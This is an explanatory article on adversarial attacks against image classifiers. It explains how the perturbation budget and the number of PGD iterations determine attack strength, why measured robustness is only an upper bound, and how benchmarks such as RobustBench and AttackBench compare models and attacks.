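# How perturbation budget and iteration count determine the strength of an adversarial attack, and whether an unlimited attack should break every model

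## Background: adversarial examples, budgets and iterative attacks

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for an altered input on which the model makes a mistake. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker typically starts from a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes its pixel values slightly. The attack's strength depends on two quantities. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to the input allowed, measured by a stated distance. The iteration count is the number of update steps the attack takes. Researchers use attacks to measure how robust a model is, so when an attack fails they need to know whether the model is robust or the search was poor.

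### Adversarial examples and threat models

A successful attack produces an adversarial example, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as an image $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ under some distance and that the model gives a label other than the true one. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), adding a pattern too faint for people to see changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" (the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the pair). The pattern changed each pixel value by .007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

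The closeness condition is needed because, if the attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, the label "gibbon" would be correct. Researchers therefore state in advance what the attacker may do, in what security engineers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses much the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks.

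An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Someone attacking a malware detector may only care about making it classify a malicious program as harmless.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's full design and parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. White-box access lets an attacker compute gradients, which most of the attacks below need. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

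An attacker's capabilities are the changes they are allowed to make. An attacker with no constraints could flip bits in the network's stored weights, or alter a picture until it showed something else, and we can't reasonably expect any classifier to resist that. For images, the usual constraint is $D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$, where $D$ measures the distance between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Limiting the size of the change doesn't suit every domain. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

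### Three ways to measure a change

A digital image is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three for each pixel of a colour one, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the list of changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances in common use:

- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.
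- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $\ell_0$ is a count of the numbers that changed at all: $\|\delta\|_0 = |\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}|$. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values differ.

Which of two changes is bigger can depend on which of these distances is used, so a budget is meaningful only if it specifies the distance. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from fully off to fully on gives a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in a colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, by 8/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of only 0.031, but an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74 and an $\ell_0$ distance of 1,024 pixels.

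A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below 0. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 part of their public leaderboard of robust models, with 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10. They took these thresholds from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget.

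### Two formulas for robustness

Given a threat model, there are two standard ways to put a number on robustness. One fixes the budget and asks how badly the model can do within it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \leq \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the true label, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, which picks the permitted $x'$ with the highest loss for each input. The formula then averages these losses over inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) builds a defence called adversarial training from the same expression, attacking the training images throughout training and adjusting the model to lower its loss on the attacked versions.

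The other formula leaves the budget open and asks how far the attacker has to go:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x') \neq y} D(x, x')\right]$$

Here $f(x')$ is the label the model returns, and the formula gives the average distance from an input to the nearest error. A minimum-norm attack tries to solve the inner problem, which is to find the smallest change that causes an error.

Most papers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideal robust accuracy requires the model to be correct under every permissible perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines it at budget ε as the share of inputs whose nearest error lies further away than ε. An input that the model misclassifies without any perturbation has its nearest error at distance zero, so it counts against the model at every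 budget.

This last convention causes confusion when papers report an attack success rate instead. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives figures that show the problem. A small network, adversarially trained on pictures of clothing, had a clean accuracy (accuracy with no attack) of 86.02% and a robust accuracy of 72.98% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Out of 10,000 test images, then, the network got 1,398 wrong to begin with, the attack flipped another 1,304, and 7,298 survived. If the attacker takes credit for all the errors, the success rate is 27.0%. If only the 8,602 images that were right at the start count as targets, it is 1,304 out of 8,602, or 15.2%. In general, for an untargeted attack on initially correct inputs,

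$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The narrower count seems better because it includes only errors that the attack caused. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, uses it, but Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies between papers. The formula also fails for targeted attacks, because an input pushed into a wrong class other than the target lowers the model's accuracy without counting as a success.

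### The one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at their attack by thinking about linear models. Suppose a model computes a score $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of its inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, $m$ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, a change too small to notice, each input adds only about 0.003 to the score on average, but the total increase is about 9.6.

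A neural network isn't linear, but close to any given input its loss is roughly so, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ plays the part of the weights: it records how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, is one line:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss on the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The method requires only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 to raise the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a more complex network to 89.4%.

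For a linear classifier with two classes, no attack within the $\ell_\infty$ budget can do better than a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. For a deep network, the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε, so a single step of that size can fail. Iterative attacks address this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

### Projected gradient descent

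Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this, and it is the standard iterative attack. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) Mądry and colleagues popularised the version below, and for an $\ell_\infty$ budget its update rule is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the permitted region. Line by line:

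1. Choose a starting point. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each number of the original image, so that the search begins somewhere inside the permitted region and not necessarily at its centre.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image. This takes one forward pass through the network, to get the output, and one backward pass, to trace how each input number affected it.
3. Step. Move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
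4. Project. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest permitted value. (Under $\ell_2$ the attacker instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.)
5. Clip. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a valid image.
6. Go back to line 2, until the attack has used up its iteration count.
7. Restart. Run the whole procedure again from a different random starting point, and count the attack as successful on this image if any run produced an error.

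For example, a red value might start at 120, with a budget of eight levels and a step size of two. The random start moves it to 125. The gradient is positive, so the first step takes it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection brings back to 128. By now the other 3,071 numbers in the image have moved too, so the gradient for this value may have changed sign. If it has, the third step takes the value down to 126. The one-step attack would have moved the value directly to 112 or 128 and left it there.

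Durgule's evaluation used these proportions, a step size of a quarter of the budget, with 20 iterations and three restarts. It computed 60 gradients per image, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

When PGD finds an adversarial example, it shows that the model can be fooled on that image within the budget. Anyone with the model can confirm this by running it on the altered image and measuring the distance from the original. If PGD finds nothing, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one because it stopped too early, used a bad step size or followed uninformative gradients (a property of some models known as gradient masking).

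So the robust accuracy that an attack reports is an upper bound on the true figure. Likewise, the distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is at least as large as the true smallest distance. Proofs work from the other side. For some networks researchers can certify that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given input, and the share of inputs with a correct label and such a certificate is a lower bound:

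$$\text{certified accuracy} \leq \text{true robust accuracy} \leq \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Computing the middle term exactly is usually infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They also report that certificates often severely understate robustness, so their leaderboard relies on attacks.

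The upper bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed better attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. A milder case is MeanSparse, a model on the RobustBench leaderboard that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed this set of four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a minimum test for new defences. A stronger attack lowered the same model's score to 73.10%.

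Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can.

### Two meanings of "unlimited"

An attack can be unlimited in the size of the change or in the amount of computation, and people often confuse the two. Carlini and colleagues use both ideas in the same paper. They advise evaluators to run an unbounded attack, which has no limit on distortion. They also ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends whatever time it takes to develop the best attack but must still stay within the perturbation budget.

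Under the usual budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has at most 17 permitted values, so there are at most $17^{3072}$ permissible images, a number with 3,780 digits. No real computer could test them all, but an attacker with unlimited computation could, and would then know for certain whether the model misclassifies any of them. If the model classifies them all correctly, the attack fails despite having unlimited computation.

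When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 no longer limits the perturbation, because it permits every valid image, including photographs of other objects. A PGD attack with 20 iterations still has only 20 iterations, but it has a far larger region to search. Many evaluators hold that such an attack must succeed anyway. Whether this rule is right depends on what the larger region contains and whether the search can reach it.

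Cryptographers have long limited the attacker's computation in their threat models, typically by assuming an attacker who can solve only problems that take a feasible (polynomial) amount of computing time. Mądry and colleagues compared their approach to this one, but restricted the kind of information the attacker uses instead. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD, and therefore that a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. Both restrictions limit how the attacker searches for a perturbation, and the threat model limits the perturbation's size separately, through ε.

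## How the perturbation budget determines attack strength

Raising the perturbation budget ε gives the attacker more images to choose from and takes none away. A perfect attacker, who finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, therefore never does worse with a larger budget. Real attacks sometimes do worse, because each run tries only a tiny share of the permitted images.

### Why more budget never hurts a perfect attacker

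Take a model $f$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a distance $D$, and let $S(\varepsilon)$ be the set of valid images within ε of $x$. If $\varepsilon_1 \leq \varepsilon_2$, every image within $\varepsilon_1$ of $x$ is also within $\varepsilon_2$ of it, so

$$S(\varepsilon_1) \subseteq S(\varepsilon_2)$$

A perfect attacker succeeds at budget ε exactly when $S(\varepsilon)$ contains some $x'$ with $f(x') \neq y$. If $S(\varepsilon_1)$ contains such an image, $S(\varepsilon_2)$ contains it too, so the attacker also succeeds at $\varepsilon_2$. This holds for every image in the test set, so the number of successes can't go down as ε grows.

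The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, and it also covers targeted attacks if we replace "$f(x') \neq y$" with "$f(x')$ is the target label". But it only applies when the budgets being compared use the same norm. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one pixel a lot, while an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel a little. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so the proof doesn't show which attack is stronger.

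The success rate at ε is the share of images that have a misclassified input within distance ε, so it cannot fall as ε grows.

An attack's success rate stays level across any range of budgets that contains no image's nearest error. Suppose three images have their nearest errors at 2, 5 and 40 levels out of 255. The attacker can cause an error on one image with a budget of 2/255, on two with 5/255, and on all three with 40/255, so raising the budget from 5/255 to 39/255 makes no difference. The success rate can also stay level however large the budget becomes. If a model labels every valid image "cat", no budget will produce an error on a picture of a cat.

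### The linear case

For a linear classifier we can calculate exactly which budget is enough. Suppose there are two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the classifier goes by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Its margin on an image is $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the label is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by $y\,(w \cdot \delta)$. As in the one-step attack, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε, here against the sign of $y w_i$, which gives

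$$\text{worst margin} = m - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

and the margin reaches zero at $\varepsilon = m / \sum_i |w_i|$.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If all 784 weights have size 0.01, their sizes sum to 7.84, and a margin of 0.5 falls to zero at ε = 0.5/7.84, or about 0.064, which is a little over 16 of the 255 levels. At ε = 0.05 the worst margin is still 0.108, so no attack can succeed on this image, but at ε = 0.07 it is −0.049, so a single well-aimed step succeeds.

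This calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. A black pixel is already at 0, so an attacker who wants to darken it gets nothing. Let $r_i$ be the room that pixel $i$ has in the useful direction, which is $x_i$ if the attacker needs to darken it and $1 - x_i$ if the attacker needs to brighten it. The largest possible drop in the margin is then

$$\sum_i |w_i| \min(\varepsilon, r_i)$$

Suppose the digit is pure black and white, and half its pixels are already at the limit in the direction the attacker wants to push them. The other 392 pixels give a drop of 3.92ε, so the attacker now needs ε of about 0.128, twice as much as before. If only 49 pixels can move, the drop never exceeds 0.49, and the attack fails even at ε = 1. A budget of 1 lets the attacker choose any valid image, so the attack can fail at that budget only if the classifier gives every valid image the same label.

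In images with intermediate greys, more and more pixels reach their minimum or maximum value as ε grows, so each further increase in the budget helps the attacker less.

### Curves of accuracy against budget

A deep network has no such formula, so evaluators measure its robust accuracy at a range of budgets and plot the results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2025) calls this plot a robustness evaluation curve. The curve starts at the model's clean accuracy, where ε = 0, and never rises as ε grows if the attacker is perfect.

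An evaluator can draw the curve in two ways. One is to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several budgets, which requires a full run per point and leaves gaps between the points. The other is to run a minimum-norm attack once, which gives the whole curve.

A minimum-norm attack must balance getting a wrong label against keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the two aims and repeats the search with different weights. DDN instead keeps a working budget, which it shrinks whenever the current image fools the model and enlarges whenever it doesn't. Both attacks return one distance per image, and the model's accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget. If an attack returns distances of 0, 3, 7, 12 and 30 for five images, in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the model misclassified the original image, then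 accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

The area under this curve is 10.4 levels, which is also the mean of the five distances. In general, the area under the true curve equals the average distance to the nearest error. The curve therefore gives both standard measures of robustness, the robust accuracy at a given ε (its height) and the average minimum distance (its area).

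Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, measured a curve of this kind on CIFAR-10. Their defence adds a second network to the classifier, which learns to work back from the label that an attack induces to the true one. They attacked the combination using PGD with 40 iterations:

| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Points lost per extra level |
|---|---|---|
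| 0 | 82.72% | |
| 8/255 | 44.83% | 4.7 |
| 16/255 | 26.59% | 2.3 |
| 32/255 | 14.66% | 0.7 |
| 64/255 | 8.12% | 0.2 |

They also report 0% accuracy at "255/25", which appears to be a misprint for 255/255. Either value allows an unlimited attack, because 255/25 is 10.2 and any budget of 1 or more is unlimited.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes at small budgets. Raising the budget from zero to 8/255 lowers accuracy by about 38 percentage points, while raising it from 32/255 to 64/255 lowers it by fewer than seven. Some of that flattening is probably real, since the images still classified correctly after a moderate attack are those that need a larger change to be misclassified. But the measured accuracies are upper bounds on the model's true robust accuracy, and they may be looser at larger budgets. At 8/255, AutoAttack brought accuracy down to 39.43%, more than five points below the PGD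 figure. Zhou and colleagues list a single step size for PGD, 0.007, and 40 steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 0.28, or 71 levels. If they used that step size at every budget, the attack at 64/255 had barely enough steps to get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region.

### Why a measured curve can rise

Measured accuracy sometimes rises when the budget increases. The proof above rules this out for a perfect attacker, who can always reuse an image that worked at a smaller budget. But when an evaluator runs PGD separately at each budget, the search at a larger budget may miss an adversarial image that the search at a smaller budget found.

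An attack with a larger budget can fail where one with a smaller budget succeeds if the step size grows with the budget, as it often does. Suppose only one number in the image matters, the model errs only when that number has risen by 3 to 4 levels, and the loss climbs towards that band from both sides. If the step size is a quarter of the budget, an attack with a budget of 4 levels moves one level at a time and reaches the band on its third step. With a budget of 20, the attack moves five levels at a time, so its first step lands on 5, beyond the band. The gradient there points back down, so the second step returns to 0, and the attack alternates between 0 and 5 until its iterations run out. Rounding and other numerical faults can also make the larger-budget attack fail.

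Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, checked for this in a small classifier, built on a simulated quantum circuit, that detects tampering with a power grid's measurements. They ran PGD separately at several budgets, with a step size proportional to the budget, and followed the loss on one example in each of 40 evaluations. In five of the 40, the loss fell somewhere along the way as the budget rose. (A fall in the loss doesn't always change the label, so fewer than five of these may have affected accuracy.)

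Friedewald and colleagues fix this by comparing each new attack's result with those from all smaller budgets, which are still permitted, and reporting the one with the highest loss. This takes almost no extra computation and guarantees that the reported loss never falls as the budget grows. They call it bookkeeping, not smoothing, which seems right because every point on the repaired curve still corresponds to a real input within the budget. Choosing by loss is also enough to keep accuracy from rising in their task, which has only two classes. With three or more, an image with a lower loss can be misclassified while one with a higher loss is classified correctly, so to guarantee that accuracy never rises, the evaluator should keep any candidate that caused an error, whatever its loss.

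The repaired curve has the right direction, but it can still be far too high everywhere. The repair also removes a useful warning, since a rising curve proves that at least one search failed. For this reason, Friedewald and colleagues also kept the unrepaired results.

An attack with a small budget can also benefit from searching a wider region, provided that the final image meets the original limit. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes an attack that widens the budget during the search and then narrows it again. On 105 robust models, this attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack and needed less computation.

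### Rankings depend on the budget

Two models' robust accuracy curves can cross, so which model ranks higher can depend on the budget. Suppose model A's nearest error is 6 levels away from every image, while model B's is 2 levels away from half the images and 20 levels away from the other half. At a budget of 4/255, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%. At 8/255, A has 0% and B still has 50%. Dong, Fu and colleagues found such reversals among published defences in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), and recommended comparing whole curves rather than single points.

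A ranking can also depend on where the evaluator measures the budget. Friedewald and colleagues compared versions of their detector with and without a module that scales down its inputs. A module that halves every input also halves every perturbation, so the model behind it seems to withstand twice the budget even if nothing else about it has improved. With the same limit on the raw measurements, average accuracy over the range of budgets was 0.395 with the module and 0.359 without it. They then shrank the budgets for the version without the module, so that the same upper bound applied to the perturbations reaching the circuit in each version. The version without the module then scored 0.539 and came out ahead. The experiment is small, with ten training runs on simulated data, and the difference between 0.395 and 0.359 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.10). But the effect of scaling follows from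 arithmetic and would arise in any classifier that rescales its inputs.

The best attack may also differ between small and large budgets. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks across the full range of budgets. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and capped the number of forward and backward passes each attack could make. AttackBench keeps the best adversarial example an attack finds during its run, because many implementations return only the last one.

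For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any of the attacks achieved. Together these distances describe a combined attack, the best available estimate of a perfect one. Each real attack then gets a score:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero. Up to that budget, $A$ is the area under the attack's own curve, and $A^*$ is the area under the combined attack's curve. With a clean accuracy of 95% and $\varepsilon_0 = 2.5$, an attack that never succeeds has an area of 2.375 and scores 0. If the combined attack's area is 1.0, an attack with an area of 1.4 scores 0.71. The final ranking averages these scores over several models.

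Only a few implementations clearly beat the rest. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in attack code, and different libraries' versions of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, so a published curve can depend on which library the evaluator used. A score of 1 means that an attack matched the best of those tested, but all of them may have missed closer errors. The area also gives equal weight to every budget up to $\varepsilon_0$, including any large enough to change what the picture shows.

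### The best results at 8/255

Most published comparisons still use one budget, usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, the highest robust accuracy that had held up at this budget was 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, achieved it by adversarially training a very large network using 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports an average robust accuracy of 53.44% across the leaderboard's 98 robust models.

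Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report the same figure in *MeanSparse*, and the stronger attack described earlier cut it to 73.10%. The comparison with 73.71% is informative because Amini and colleagues built MeanSparse from Bartoldson and colleagues' network. After training, they added an operation that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. The gradient through the operation is zero for the values it replaces, which hampers gradient-based attacks. The stronger attack substitutes a usable gradient.

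The same thing happened when Amini and colleagues added the operation to another network, which had originally scored 71.07%. The modified version scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the stronger attack. In both cases the modified network scored below the original under the stronger attack, so the apparent gain came from using a weaker one. For this reason, RobustBench asks for outside evaluations and ranks models by the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved.

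### When a larger budget changes the right answer

In all these figures, an attack counts as successful when the model's label differs from the original one. This is fair when the change is small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a picture of another class to a human viewer. Once ε reaches $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the permitted region contains an image for which the original label is wrong. Labelling that image correctly would count as an error, while keeping the original label would not, so a perfect classifier's robust accuracy would have to fall.

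Tramèr and colleagues call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example when people see a new class but the model's label stays the same. To make such images, they took an MNIST digit, found the closest training image of a different class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones, and an image counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

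| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Labels changed, automated | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One tested model was mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the automated images at that budget, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's label won't change, even though many of these images should get a new label.

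Training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. Among the images at ε = 0.3 that changed people's labels, an undefended network matched the new labels on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that budget matched none. The sample is small, since only about a fifth of the automated images changed people's labels, but networks matched fewer of the new labels as their training budget increased.

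A better distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues show that finding one is as hard as classifying the pictures in the first place. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

For colour photographs, the correct label starts to change at much smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and 32/255 was enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. The last two points on Zhou and colleagues' curve, at 32/255 and 64/255, are in this range, so some of the answers counted as errors there may be correct.

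In some tasks, the correct label can change at any budget above zero. Friedewald and colleagues' detector sorts grid measurements into tampered and untampered. The attack is also tampering, so any perturbation of an untampered record makes "tampered" the correct label. When they repeated the test using only records that had already been tampered with, the scaling module no longer had a statistically significant advantage, even with the same limit on the raw measurements.

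Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of the problem at 8/255 itself. They trained hundreds of networks, varying their size and the amount and quality of the data, and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however much computing power goes into training. To see why, they took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack and had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the attacked versions.

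They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the labellers couldn't reliably see the original class. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the model. Assuming people would get all the other 7,371 test images right, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The agreement between the two numbers is suggestive, but the human figure is rough. It comes from three people who worked on the project, and it assumes a perfect score on images they never labelled. They also mislabelled some of the 2,629 images in their unattacked form, so the attack didn't cause the whole shortfall. Still, each labeller's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked versions, which is hard to explain if a change of 8/255 never changes the correct label.

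Dropping the 727 invalid images would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy of people to 96.46%. RobustBench has kept the original labels and still lists 73.71%, and Bunzel's 2026 comparison also uses RobustBench's figures. It would be hard to make a permanent list of images to exclude, because the attack produces different images for each model. The problem of invalid images may also grow as models improve, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks produced images that fooled people more easily than those from attacks on ordinary networks.

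## How the iteration count determines attack strength

How well an attack uses its perturbation budget depends on how many iterations it runs. One step is enough on a linear model, but a deep network can take hundreds. An attack that stops too early makes the model look more robust than it is.

Adding iterations can make an attack much stronger, but the effect varies between networks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks using PGD with 10 steps and again with 200. Of the images that ViT-B/16 initially classified correctly, 60.1% survived the 10-step attack and 8.4% survived the 200-step attack. For DINO ViT-S/16, the share that survived was only 2.0 percentage points lower with 200 steps than with 10.

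### Why a linear model needs one step and a curved one needs more

Huang and colleagues split the result of an attack into parts that show what iterating adds. Let $M$ be the margin on the original image, meaning the score of the true class minus the score of its closest rival, and let $g$ be the gradient of that margin. If the margin were exactly linear, the best perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget would lower it by $L = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, as in the linear case above. Let $D_1$ be the drop that a single full-size step actually achieves and $D_T$ the drop after $T$ iterations. Then define

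$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L - D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho = \frac{D_T - D_1}{L}$$

Here λ compares the margin with the predicted drop, κ is how far the single step fell short of the prediction, and ρ is what the extra iterations gained. The margin after the attack, in units of $L$, is

$$\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho$$

and the image survives if this is positive. In a linear model the prediction is exact, so κ = 0, and there is nothing left to gain, so ρ = 0. The image survives exactly when λ is above 1, however many iterations the attacker runs.

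Curvature changes this because the best direction for one pixel can depend on what the others have done. Suppose an image has two numbers, the attacker may change each by up to 1 unit, and changes of $a$ and $b$ give a margin of

$$1 - 0.5a - 0.1b + 0.8ab$$

At the original image, a small increase in either number lowers the margin, so the one-step attack raises both by 1. The last term then adds 0.8, and the margin ends at 1.2, higher than it started. PGD with steps of 0.25 also raises both numbers at first, but after one step the gradient for $b$ has changed sign, so the attack lowers $b$ from then on while it keeps raising $a$. The fifth step reaches $a = 1$, $b = -0.75$, where the margin is −0.025 and the label is wrong. The sixth brings the margin to −0.2. In the notation above, λ is 1.67, κ is 1.33 and ρ is 2.33.

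The final margin of a short attack may not reveal this curvature. The margin is the same whether κ and ρ are both 0 or both 1, but when both are 1, the surface is curved and a longer attack may make more progress. Huang and colleagues compared such images on one network, with similar λ and similar results after 10 steps. Of the images with low κ and ρ, 91.7% survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those with high values of both.

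Across the 42 networks, the survival rate after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with how much survival fell later (−0.006), while the median ρ after 10 steps had a correlation of 0.811. The median ρ from a short attack can therefore help predict the later drop without the computing time of a long attack, which rose from 2 GPU-hours at 10 steps to 41 at 200. Huang and colleagues used a small $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, chosen so that a fair share of images would survive the short attack, and the drops might be a different size on networks trained to resist larger changes.

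### How far an attack can move

Each iteration can move a pixel by at most $\alpha$, so $T$ iterations can move it by at most $T\alpha$. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the permitted region in four steps. A random start might put it at the opposite edge, 16/255 away, and it would then need eight steps. In general, an attack needs at least $\varepsilon/\alpha$ steps to reach the edge from the centre and $2\varepsilon/\alpha$ to cross the region.

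Suppose an evaluator wants an unbounded attack and raises ε to 1 but leaves the other settings alone. Twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 40/255, or about 0.16, from its starting value. If the attack starts at the original image, it is still bounded, because it can't get close to most of the images that the new budget allows. Turning a black pixel white would take 128 steps. A pixel moves the full 40/255 only if the gradient keeps the same sign for all 20 steps. If the sign flipped at random, the pixel would typically end up about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, steps from its start, which is about 9/255.

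At ε = 1, a random start adds a random amount between −1 and +1 to every pixel value and clips the result, which leaves a picture that is mostly noise. The attack may then succeed because the model mislabels the noise, with the 20 steps contributing very little.

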